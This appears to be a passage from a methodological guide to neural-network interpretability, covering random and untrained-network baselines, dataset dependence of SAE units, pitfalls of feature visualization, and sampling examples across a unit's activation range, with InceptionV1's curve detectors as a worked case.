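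So BERT does have some directions whose meaning carries over between datasets, but a trend in one dataset doesn't reliably show which ones. Some of the 1.9% of pairs don't have a meaning that carries over, because the token became more common along the neuron in one dataset and less common in another. The token became more common in all four datasets for only 0.8% of pairs, and less common in all four for another 0.8%. The tokens with the most consistent trends were mainly the quotation mark and common words such as "can" and "is", which are not what researchers usually hope to find.

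The study covers one model from 2018 and one way of representing a whole sentence. It covers only the final layer, apart from an informal look at layers 2 and 7.

### When neurons do beat random directions

The comparison with random directions predates the BERT study and has produced conflicting results. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the comparison on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and on a network that reads handwritten digits. The top images for random directions seemed to share properties, such as a rounded lower stroke in the digits, just as those for single neurons did. They concluded that neurons are no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. But their evidence was rows of images, and they didn't use blind annotators or compare the rows with random sets of images.

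In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which every pixel was already labeled with visual concepts from a list. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the areas where the unit was most active overlapped enough with the areas showing that concept. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a random direction without losing information. After the rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a detector.

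The two results are compatible, because the images that score highest along a random direction can resemble one another without matching any concept on a list written beforehand. Matching a specified concept is the harder test, and the relevant one when researchers expect a particular feature.

Whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions can also depend on the type of layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that rotation made units less interpretable in a standard ResNet-50, another image network, but not in a version without the activation function. This function acts on each neuron's value separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, which gives individual neurons a special role. BERT doesn't apply one directly to its final-layer outputs, which may be why its neurons did no better than random directions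 there.

### SAE units and the choice of dataset

Researchers developed SAEs partly to find better units than neurons, and there is good evidence that SAEs do find them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 random SAE units with 100 random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A language model wrote a label for each one, then used the label to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the SAE units. This is stronger evidence than a set of hand-picked examples because the units were sampled at random. However, the comparison with neurons doesn't show how random directions or an untrained network would have scored.

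SAE units still depend on the dataset. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that many units in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B were less active on RedPajama than on the Pile, both large text collections. The units that were active were about equally interpretable on both. This is only partly reassuring, because most BERT neurons also looked interpretable on each dataset, but their interpretations differed between datasets.

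*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a unit that fires on "living room" in English but not on French. In an English dataset, its top examples would fit the label "living rooms" perfectly and wouldn't reveal that the unit fails on French.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched Gemma 2 SAEs for an expected feature that indicates whether the model can recognize a question as answerable. The units they found transferred inconsistently between datasets. Classifiers trained on the model's own activations also gave very uneven results on new datasets, so switching from SAE units to another kind of unit might not solve the problem.

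### Untrained networks

A random direction in a trained network still reflects what the network has learned. To find out what training contributes, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on normal and randomized versions of the models, sampled 100 units from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B label the units and predict from the labels where they fired. The prediction scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped in the largest model, but the randomized networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

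As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so "coffee" had a different input each time it appeared. Scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the randomized networks did well because a token normally has the same input vector every time, and random layers transform that vector without erasing its information. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the few properties present and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer with weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The list z is unchanged, and an SAE only has to find the new directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the result this argument explains.

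Most of the units found in the randomized networks fired on a single token. One fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Another, from an untrained model, fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. If the dataset had been a shoe shop's website, this unit's top examples would all have been about shoes. The trained models had more units that fired on various tokens and still fitted their labels.

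If an expected feature is closely tied to a word, a unit that matches it could plausibly appear without training. For example, an untrained network may well have a unit for the token "coffee". To show that training produced something more, a researcher would need to find a unit that also responds to "espresso" and to descriptions of coffee that never name it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Let T be the score of the trained network, for example the number of coffee texts in the top ten of the best unit. The researcher repeats the whole analysis, including any search, on B networks with random weights, and calculates

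p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, p can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048, however well the unit scores.

The paper applied the test to probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layers with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed the random-weight baseline. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the input tokens, and the test measures what training added.

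Another option is to keep the trained network and randomize part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* set the weights that determine which inputs activate each unit to random values and froze them. About 30% of the units still got labels that predicted their firing with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In a milder variant, each unit's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This variant scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. The small gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because a direction can turn by 37 degrees and still meet the limit, and the weights that decide when a unit fires were trained without constraint.

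### Neurons that may escape the illusion

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that "next-token neurons" may avoid the illusion. Each of these neurons has output weights that point strongly towards one token, so when it fires, the model becomes more likely to predict that token. Neo and colleagues found them in GPT-2 and Pythia models from the weights alone, so a label such as "promotes the word *go*" has support that doesn't depend on any dataset.

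They also took the top prompts from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets of code, books, academic papers and other text. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they tabulate contains prompts from at least two of those datasets, and 37 contain prompts from three to five.

The argument from the weights is convincing about what a neuron does to the output, but it doesn't establish which inputs make the neuron fire. The mixture of datasets is weaker evidence. A set of 20 prompts counts as drawing on two datasets even if 19 come from one of them, and a combined ranking can hide what the neuron responds to in datasets where it is less active. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation only in certain contexts.

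### Running the checks

A researcher testing whether a unit responds to coffee can combine most of these checks in one blind exercise. They should use at least three datasets that differ in source and style and that all contain some texts about coffee. From each dataset, they take the unit's top ten texts, the top ten texts for each of about 30 random directions, and about 30 sets of ten texts chosen at random. If they found the unit through a search, they should run the same search on the random directions and use only the best ones.

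Someone else then shuffles the sets and removes anything that reveals where they came from. Two annotators who haven't heard of the coffee hypothesis write down whatever each set has in common. Two others get the written definition of coffee and mark whether each text fits it. The first pair can find a rival label, such as recipes, that annotators looking only for coffee might miss.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a task that gives annotators less room to read a pattern into the examples. They had to spot an intruder, a text that didn't activate the unit, among others that did. People were right 65% of the time across 56 SAE units, and 78% of the time with the most strongly activating examples. The task has a correct answer and needs no label, so it can show that the examples have something recognizable in common, but not that it is the concept a researcher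 expected, such as coffee.

| Result of the blind exercise | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The unit's top texts are about coffee in every dataset, and those of the controls aren't | The label has passed this test, although the unit may still respond to other things at lower activations |
| They are about coffee in one dataset and about something else in the others | The label holds at most for that dataset, and the unit may be polysemantic |
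| Random sets are about coffee nearly as often | The dataset is full of coffee and can't test the label |
| Random directions do as well as the unit, but random sets don't | Coffee texts lie at the edge of the activation space, and the unit isn't special |
| The best unit in an untrained network does as well | The unit may detect only the token "coffee" |
| The annotators disagree about which texts fit | The definition is too vague to test |

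Comparing against the untrained network in the table takes the most work of these checks because it requires a separate run of the whole analysis. It is most useful when the expected feature is supposed to be abstract, and least useful when the hypothesis is only that some unit responds to a word.

A failure in one dataset isn't always evidence against the label. Suppose the unit reaches an activation of 9 on restaurant reviews but never exceeds 2 on legal documents. The top legal documents then show the unit's behavior when weakly active, so comparing them with the top reviews mixes up the effects of dataset and activation level. This problem is common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets across all of BERT's neurons, the ranges of the top-ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. Researchers should therefore report activation values next to the examples.

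## What a feature visualization can and cannot confirm

Top-activating examples depend heavily on the dataset. Feature visualization creates an image instead of selecting one from the dataset, but the picture depends on the researcher's choices as well as the unit. The researcher chooses a penalty, a starting image and which results to show, and then has to interpret a picture of something that may not exist.

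### Activation maximization step by step

Activation maximization is the name for the pixel-by-pixel procedure behind feature visualization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives its update rule as

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

Here x is the image, a is the unit's activation, and ∂a/∂x lists how quickly a rises as each pixel gets brighter. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The procedure generally finds only a local maximum, an image where no small change would raise the activation. The researcher has to decide when to stop.

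Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels with brightness p and q between 0 and 1, and the unit computes a = 2p − q. From p = q = 0.5, one step with η = 0.1 gives p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, which raises the activation from 0.5 to 1.0. Further steps lead to a white pixel beside a black one, where the activation is 2.

With a penalty of (p − q)² for the jump between the pixels, the best image is instead p = 1 and q = 0.5, a white pixel beside a grey one. If the penalty is five times as strong, q rises to 0.9 and the edge nearly disappears. The unit is the same in all three cases, but someone looking at the third image wouldn't guess that the unit responds to a sharp edge.

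Researchers accept this distortion because the noise-like patterns that appear without a penalty are usually worse. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sorts the remedies, called regularizers, into three families. Some penalize fine detail, which also suppresses genuine edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each optimization step, so that only patterns that still activate the feature after these changes remain. The strongest use a model trained on real images to keep the result realistic, but then it may be unclear which parts of the image came from that model and which from the network being studied.

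Newer methods have the same trade-off. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images. In a test on the classes of a ResNet-50, a separate image model named the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 6.7% for a standard method and 69.1% for real photographs. For a unit inside the network, however, the reference images are the patches of training images that score highest for it, so VITAL's picture isn't independent of the top-activating examples. VITAL does give less weight to details that don't contribute to the unit's activation, which may remove some irrelevant backgrounds.

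### Where expectation affects the picture

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) shows that many choices can favour an expected feature. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts human brain activity. Bladon and Bent first listed what neuroscience would lead them to expect for each of seven brain regions, such as faces for the fusiform face area. They then generated images to maximize the network's predictions for each region, using five random starts per region.

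All five pictures for the face area had face-like parts. But the picture with the highest activation wasn't always the most face-like, and the researchers replaced one of the five in their main figure with the clearest face they had produced. They disclose this and recommend choosing representative pictures by inspection instead of by activation. That is reasonable for illustrating a result, but not for testing whether a region prefers faces, because researchers would be selecting evidence by how well it fits the conclusion.

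The expected result also partly influenced the settings. The researchers chose them through comparisons that all used the face area, and they preferred greyscale because colour added fine texture that raised the activation without looking like a face. But they then used the same settings for every region, so the differences between regions come from the network.

Some of the expectations were also hard to contradict. The images were static, so finding nothing for a motion-sensitive region would have been unsurprising, but the researchers counted streaks as "frozen motion". They were more careful with a region that prefers scenes, where they declined to call straight lines scenes or buildings. A stronger test would have been to shuffle all 35 pictures and ask people who didn't know which region each came from to match them to the seven regions, with about five correct matches expected from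 guessing.

Knowing the label makes an ambiguous picture easier to accept. In a study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues first asked participants how well a picture matched a given word. They note that this task is the most biased because the word reveals what the picture should show. In another task, participants described the picture in their own words, and the researchers measured how close the description was to the true class. VITAL did best in both tasks, but a researcher who already expects a picture to show coffee is always judging it as participants did in the first task, with the word already in mind.

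| Choice | How it can favour the expected feature | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Regularizer | The researcher adjusts it until the feature appears | Settle it on other units, then show results with at least two regularizers |
| Starting image | A picture of the feature steers the result towards it | Start from noise, and decide the number of starts beforehand |
| Displayed picture | The clearest result stands in for the rest | Show every run with its activation |
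| Interpretation | The label tells the viewer what to see | Ask people who don't know the label to describe the picture |

### Features that a single picture blends or leaves out

Even a well-controlled feature visualization may show only part of what a polysemantic unit responds to. Suppose a unit's response to cat faces can reach 9 and its response to car bodies can reach 7. If the unit's activation is the larger of these two responses, the image that maximizes it shows only a cat. If the activation is their sum, the image combines both, perhaps as headlights in a furry face, although no photograph in the dataset looks like that.

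Olah and colleagues reduce the problem by optimizing several images together and adding a "diversity term" that penalizes similarity among them. Judging from a single picture, one InceptionV1 unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. The diverse pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture. For another unit, the diverse pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

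The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, just because they make the images differ from one another. An unexpected object in one image is therefore a reason to test that object, but it isn't yet evidence that the unit responds to it.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, use different starting images instead. For a unit that represents a class, such as "grocery store", their method works as follows:

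1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of that class through the network, and record 4,096 activations from a late layer for each.
2. Compress these activations to two dimensions and divide the images into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Start activation maximization from each average.

For "grocery store", this produced separate pictures of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront. The network classified some of them more confidently as another class, such as "fig", than as a grocery store.

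The method is much better at showing variety within a label than at finding responses outside that label. For a class unit, it clusters only images of that class, so it would never produce a picture of a library for a grocery-store unit that also fires on libraries. For units inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues cluster the 2% of validation images with the highest activations, which can reveal unrelated features but misses features that activate the unit less strongly. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so ten pictures don't show that a unit has ten features. Different starting images lead to different pictures, so starting from photographs of coffee could favour a picture of coffee.

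*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single image that most activates a feature with a sample of images. The method draws each image x with probability proportional to p(x)e^(βa(x)), where p(x) is how common the image is naturally, a(x) is how strongly it activates the feature, and a larger β favours stronger activation. The paper proves that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images.

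For example, suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the 1% of images that show espresso, 2 on the 4% that show tea, and 0 on the rest. With β = 2, espresso would make up 56% of the sample and tea 30%, while a single best image would show only espresso. With β = 5, tea would fall below 3%, so a researcher could hide the tea images by raising β. The method also relies on an image generator to represent p(x), so it can miss whatever the generator rarely produces.

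### Does the network treat the pictures like photographs?

A visualization could show every feature and still mislead if the network processed it differently from a real image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that this is possible by adding units to InceptionV1 that made its visualizations show unrelated things, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

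Their more important experiment used an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualized units in its last layer, each of which represents a known class, and fed the visualizations into the network. If the visualization for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

For each layer, they used rank correlation to measure how similar the activations were between two photographs of the same class (s), two photographs of different classes (d), and a photograph and a visualization of the same class (v). They then put v on a scale where different-class photographs score 0 and same-class photographs score 1:

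score = (v − d) / (s − d).

For example, if s is 0.5, d is 0.2 and v is 0.23, the score is 0.1.

The score was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers. Cat photographs produced activations about as similar to those from cat visualizations as to those from photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

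This conclusion is a little too strong. Two photographs of aeroplanes may have similar activations partly because both contain sky, and a picture that isolates the aeroplane should lose that similarity. A low score could therefore partly reflect the method leaving out backgrounds, which is useful. But the similarity is also missing well into the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects, so this is unlikely to explain all of it.

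The check also covers only last-layer units, one visualization method and one network. Researchers usually want to interpret units inside the network, where they have no known class to compare with. Even a visualization that passes the check could be unreliable, since it could produce similar activations overall and still give the wrong idea of what one unit detects.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, including dataset examples. For instance, visualizations were only one of several kinds of evidence for curve detectors. If a unit is expected to detect coffee and its visualization shows a cup, that is a good reason to test the unit, but it shouldn't count as a passed test.

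### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that better optimization can't solve the problem in general. Even if a researcher knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and exactly which inputs produce them, the unit's activations on other inputs can be almost anything between those two values.

Suppose a unit's activation depends only on how much of an image is brown, from x = 0 to x = 1. It is 0 when x = 0 and 10 when x = 1. These three units all fit that description:

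| Unit | Activation at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 10 | 5 |
| Stays near 0 until x = 0.99, then rises steeply | Near 0 |
| Rises steeply to nearly 10 by x = 0.01 | Near 10 |

The safest guess for x = 0.5 is 5, which can be wrong by nearly 5. More generally, the theorem shows that any method of predicting a unit's behavior from its two extremes will be wrong by at least half the range between them for some possible unit. This holds for neural networks, and even for functions that never decrease.

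If the researcher knew that the activation rose linearly, the two extremes would be enough in this example, but they wouldn't be enough with two inputs. The units 9p + q and p + 9q both have their minimum of 0 at p = q = 0 and their maximum of 10 at p = q = 1. But when p = 1 and q = 0, the first unit has an activation of 9 and the second has an activation of 1.

The theorem describes the worst case, so real units may not usually behave this way. But it does show that a visualization can't establish a label without further knowledge about the unit. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change with the input can help, for instance, but researchers rarely have a useful one.

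The input that activates a unit most strongly can also look nothing like the inputs that normally activate it. Leavitt and Morcos report an example from Huszár (2017), in which a unit responds to images of random noise, but optimization produces a plain grey square.

Suppose a unit's activation measures how probable an image is as noise, where each pixel varies around medium grey with standard deviation σ. The most probable value for every pixel is medium grey, so the most probable image is a grey square. But the pixels of a real noise image are almost never all close to medium grey. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the typical distance from the grey square is √65,536 × σ = 256σ. A researcher who expected a noise detector would see a grey square in the feature visualization and probably reject a correct label.

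### Whether visualizations help people predict activations

A visualization could still be useful if people can use it to predict how a unit will respond to real images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units in InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced very low activation, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

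Ten participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time with natural images from the dataset, and answered faster. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, with 72% accuracy for visualizations and 91% for natural images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is how many papers present visualizations, accuracy was only about 65% for visualizations and 73% for natural images.

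Experts did no better than other people, so experience with neural networks doesn't seem to solve the problem. Accuracy was also not significantly higher for units that researchers had picked as particularly interpretable. This is evidence against the worry that published pictures are unusually informative, but it is weak because the experiments were small.

Natural images had an advantage in this task because participants were also judging natural photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. They also made the task as easy as possible by choosing two photographs near the extremes of the unit's activation, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy a researcher should normally expect.

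*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the experiment to nine models and 767 randomly chosen units, with more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither larger models nor more data made units easier to interpret, and visualizations remained less helpful than natural images. These models are small by current standards, so the findings may not hold for much larger ones.

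The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models by using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy with visualizations fell close to chance, even though these photographs still activate a unit more strongly than 99% of images do. Accuracy with natural examples also dropped sharply, but it started higher.

This is the most direct evidence against using visualizations to confirm labels, because a label should also apply to images that activate the unit strongly but not maximally. Tests like this no longer always need thousands of human answers. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score for a unit's interpretability that correlates well with the human results.

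### Separating causes from correlates

The best argument for feature visualization is that natural images can't easily separate a feature from whatever accompanies it. Suppose a unit responds only to coffee, but its top examples all show cafés. Someone who has seen those examples could do well in the prediction task by always choosing the photograph that looks more like a café. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization shows what a unit actually responds to, because the optimized image doesn't have to include the café.

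Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to decide which copy activated the unit more, so recognizing the scene wasn't enough.

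Online participants were right about 67% of the time with visualizations, and did about equally well with natural images or a mixture of the two. They were still right 60% of the time with no reference images, and simple rules such as keeping the main object visible scored 63%. Visualizations therefore helped a little, but showed no sign of the special advantage expected from the argument.

The experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest advantage. The squares were 90 pixels wide, too large to isolate small details. One group saw natural images with everything blurred except the most important patch, and even this group did no better. This suggests the task was hard for reasons other than poor reference images.

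The argument does hold for a narrower claim. If a visualization with no café strongly activates a coffee unit, the unit doesn't need a café to fire. You can't learn this from a dataset in which every coffee cup is in a café. But the visualization doesn't prove that the cup is responsible, because fine texture may cause much of the activation. In Bladon and Bent's study, an optimized face produced about four times the predicted response of a real photograph (0.339 against 0.080). They tried only one photograph, but a face-like shape alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. A strong response to an ordinary photograph of a coffee cup on a white background would be better evidence that the unit responds to coffee without a café.

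## Sampling examples across the whole activation range

A unit comes close to its highest activation on only a small share of the inputs that make it fire. To see the rest, researchers can sample examples from every level of activation.

### The procedure

1. Run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every input, and plot how often each value occurs.
2. Cut the range between zero and the maximum into bins.
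3. Draw the same number of inputs at random from each bin, along with some inputs on which the unit doesn't fire.
4. Shuffle the examples, hide their activations, and ask people who have only the written definition to classify each one.
5. Restore the activations and plot the share of each class in every bin.

Hiding the activations matters most in the middle of the range, where many examples are borderline. Someone who knows that a text about a bakery strongly activated the coffee unit will be tempted to count it as coffee. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) warn about this kind of confirmation bias in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They generated pictures at evenly spaced points along directions in InceptionV1, and noted that people are more likely to notice a change they have already hypothesized. They published their interpretations so that readers could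 check them, but that doesn't make them blind. They had listed seven properties to look for in each of two layers, and one of their methods found all seven in both layers. Their main figure shows only the six "most informative" of 32 pictures per direction, so researchers can still select examples after sampling the whole range.

Some bins may contain too few inputs to sample. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2020) describes an alternative, which uses a generator to look for images that differ from one another as much as possible while keeping the neuron's activation within a chosen range. For a neuron that represents the class "volcano", images at both high and low activation contained volcanoes, but those at high activation had more lava and smoke. Generated images can suggest what makes a unit fire weakly or strongly, but they can't show how common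 each kind of input is because they don't come from a dataset.

### A unit that looks perfect at the top

Suppose a unit labelled "coffee" fires on 10,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a dataset, with activations scaled so that the maximum is 1. Blind labellers classify a sample from each quarter of the range. Scaling their results up to all 10,000 firings gives this table.

| Activation | Firings | Share about coffee | Coffee firings | Mean activation | Total activation | Total from coffee |
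|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 0.10 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 0.35 | 525 | 210 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 400 | 80% | 320 | 0.60 | 240 | 192 |
| 0.75–1 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0.85 | 85 | 85 |
| Whole range | 10,000 | 18% | 1,820 | 0.165 | 1,650 | 567 |

The top twenty examples are all about coffee, and so are the top hundred, but only 18% of all firings are. Weighting each firing by its activation raises the figure to 567/1,650, or about 34%. In general, if bin b contains n firings with mean activation m, and a share s of them has the property, the two figures are

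share of firings = Σ n s / Σ n

share of activation = Σ n m s / Σ n m,

where the sums run over all bins. The second formula assumes that, within a bin, inputs with and without the property have the same mean activation.

It is easy to leave out the n in these formulas by mistake. A researcher who labels 25 examples from each bin and pools the 100 labels will find that roughly 58% are about coffee, because the bin with the 100 strongest firings then counts as much as the bin with the 8,000 weakest.

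### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The bins in the table have equal width, each covering a quarter of the range. Equal-count bins would each contain 2,500 firings. Because most activations lie near zero, the lowest three of these bins would all fall below 0.25 and show about 10% coffee. The top bin would combine the remaining 500 firings below 0.25 with all those above 0.25, and would show about 43%. Nobody looking at these four bins could tell that every firing above 0.75 is about coffee. A sample of 25 examples from the top bin would include, on average, only one of the strongest hundred firings.

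Equal-width bins have the opposite weakness, because only 25 examples represent the 8,000 firings in the lowest bin. If 5% of those firings were about tyres, the sample would contain none of them 28% of the time. Taking 25 examples per bin also gives a slightly less precise estimate of the overall share of coffee than drawing 100 firings at random, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points instead of 8.

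Equal-width bins are therefore better for finding the activation at which a label stops working, while a random sample of firings is better for estimating how often the label is right. A plot with equal-width bins should give the number of firings per bin. Checking more examples helps most in the lowest bin, which contributes most of the uncertainty about how often the label is right overall.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) avoided relying on top examples by dividing the activation range into 11 equal-width intervals to evaluate SAE units from a one-layer language model. An annotator who didn't know which units were neurons scored 412 intervals from 162 SAE units and neurons. The median score was 12 for intervals from SAE units and 0 for those from neurons. Intervals scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant the annotator couldn't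 form a hypothesis. The only annotator, though, was one of the paper's authors. Gorton later took a similar approach with ten intervals in her search for missing curve detectors.

### The curve detectors as a model case

The study of InceptionV1's curve detectors is the most useful example to follow, because the researchers combined range sampling with several other tests. They separated four claims:

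- Causality: the units respond to curves, and not to something that often accompanies curves.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curves, whatever the radius, colour or brightness.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, they cover curves of every orientation.

Much of the work focused on one neuron, 3b:379, because labelling images by hand takes so long. The researchers expected the results to apply to the other curve detectors in the same layer. The network sets negative values to zero, and 3b:379 averages about −200 before this step, so it fires in only 11% of cases. Above zero, higher activations become exponentially rarer.

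If a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of firings above a threshold t is e^(−t/m), and those firings contribute a share (1 + t/m)e^(−t/m) of the total activation. At a threshold of three times the mean, this gives about 5% of firings and 20% of activation. Strong firings therefore contribute disproportionately, but most of the activation still comes from weaker ones.

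The researchers first arranged randomly sampled images by the neuron's activation. The images with the highest activations contained curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Those with weakly positive activations contained imperfect curves, which were too flat or had slightly the wrong orientation. Images with activations around zero mostly contained straight lines or had no arcs, and those with the most negative activations contained curves facing a very different way. One would expect this gradual change from a curve detector.

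#### Clocks and curves

Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most were photographs of clocks. Range sampling alone can't show whether a neuron responds to the clock or to its curved rim, so the researchers used attribution, which calculates how much each earlier neuron contributed to the activation. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the neuron's value is b + Σ wh, where b is a constant, h is the activation of a neuron in the previous layer, and w is the weight connecting the two. Each earlier neuron contributes its product wh. For example, an arc neuron with an activation of 50 and a weight of 4 contributes 200, while a numeral neuron with an activation of 80 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 8.

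The researchers used feature visualization to picture these contributions, and the pictures showed curves. This is good evidence against the clock hypothesis, but the pictures are less certain than the arithmetic. Attribution goes back only one layer, and the people who interpreted the results expected curves. The pictures also used the absolute size of each contribution, so they included features that lowered the neuron's activation as well as those that raised it.

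#### Labelling 800 images

One of the researchers then labelled over 800 images without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit range of activation. The four classes were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images without a curve, and "opposing" curves, whose orientation differed by more than 45 degrees from the feature visualization. The classes separated cleanly by activation, and almost all of the strongly activating images were labelled as curves.

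Many images that activated neuron 3b:379 less strongly were labelled as having neither a curve nor an imperfect curve. Attribution suggested that many of them did contain subtle curves. The labeller had looked at so many curves that afterimages made it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion. The researchers concluded that the neuron detected curves better than a person in these cases.

They may be right, but expectation can bias the labels again here, even after blind labelling. If researchers look again only at images where the neuron fired and the labeller saw no curve, any labels they change will make the neuron look more selective for curves. A fair check would be to mix those images with unrelated ones on which the neuron didn't fire, and have someone else look for subtle curves in all of them.

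The activations were hidden, but the labeller was an author who knew what the neuron should detect. Nobody else labelled the same images, so there is no measure of agreement between labellers. The definitions also referred to the neuron's feature visualization. That is reasonable for testing whether the neuron responds consistently to one kind of curve, but it means the property was defined partly from the neuron being tested.

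#### Weighting by activation

The result looked much worse on a plot of how often each activation occurs. Strong activations were too rare to see, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to fall where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, because there were so many more images there.

The researchers didn't publish a precision–recall curve because recall, the share of curves on which the neuron fires, would have depended mainly on labelling errors among images with little or no activation. In a million images, about 890,000 wouldn't activate the neuron. If the labeller mistook just 1% of these for curves, that would add 8,900 false misses.

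They instead weighted each activation by its size to get its contribution to the neuron's expected (average) activation, the same calculation that gave 34% for the invented coffee unit. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The researchers considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

The 55% figure is weak evidence that the neuron responds to only one feature. If even a third of the remaining 45% came from one unrelated kind of image, the neuron would have a substantial second function. The evidence against a second function comes mainly from the attribution pictures and the feature visualizations, which showed curves even when the researchers encouraged variety.

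#### Artificial curves and angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs, so the researchers also drew their own and varied the orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii, and changes in color or fill made little difference. This is strong evidence that the neuron responds to curves in general, and it counts against the clock hypothesis, since a drawn arc has no numerals or hands. But barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is less reliable than its average behavior suggests.

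A rival hypothesis was that 3b:379 responds to any shape with the right orientation. To test it, the researchers drew angles. The neuron responded weakly when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. The researchers then rounded the angle's corner in steps, and the maximum activation rose each time, which the rival hypothesis doesn't predict. Angles are only one alternative, but a sensible one to test because they are so similar to curves.

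To test the family claim, the researchers rotated images and recorded how every curve neuron in the layer responded. Each neuron responded most at its preferred orientation, and as one stopped firing, another usually started. But "every orientation" was an overstatement, because the family's coverage had gaps, which Gorton later investigated.

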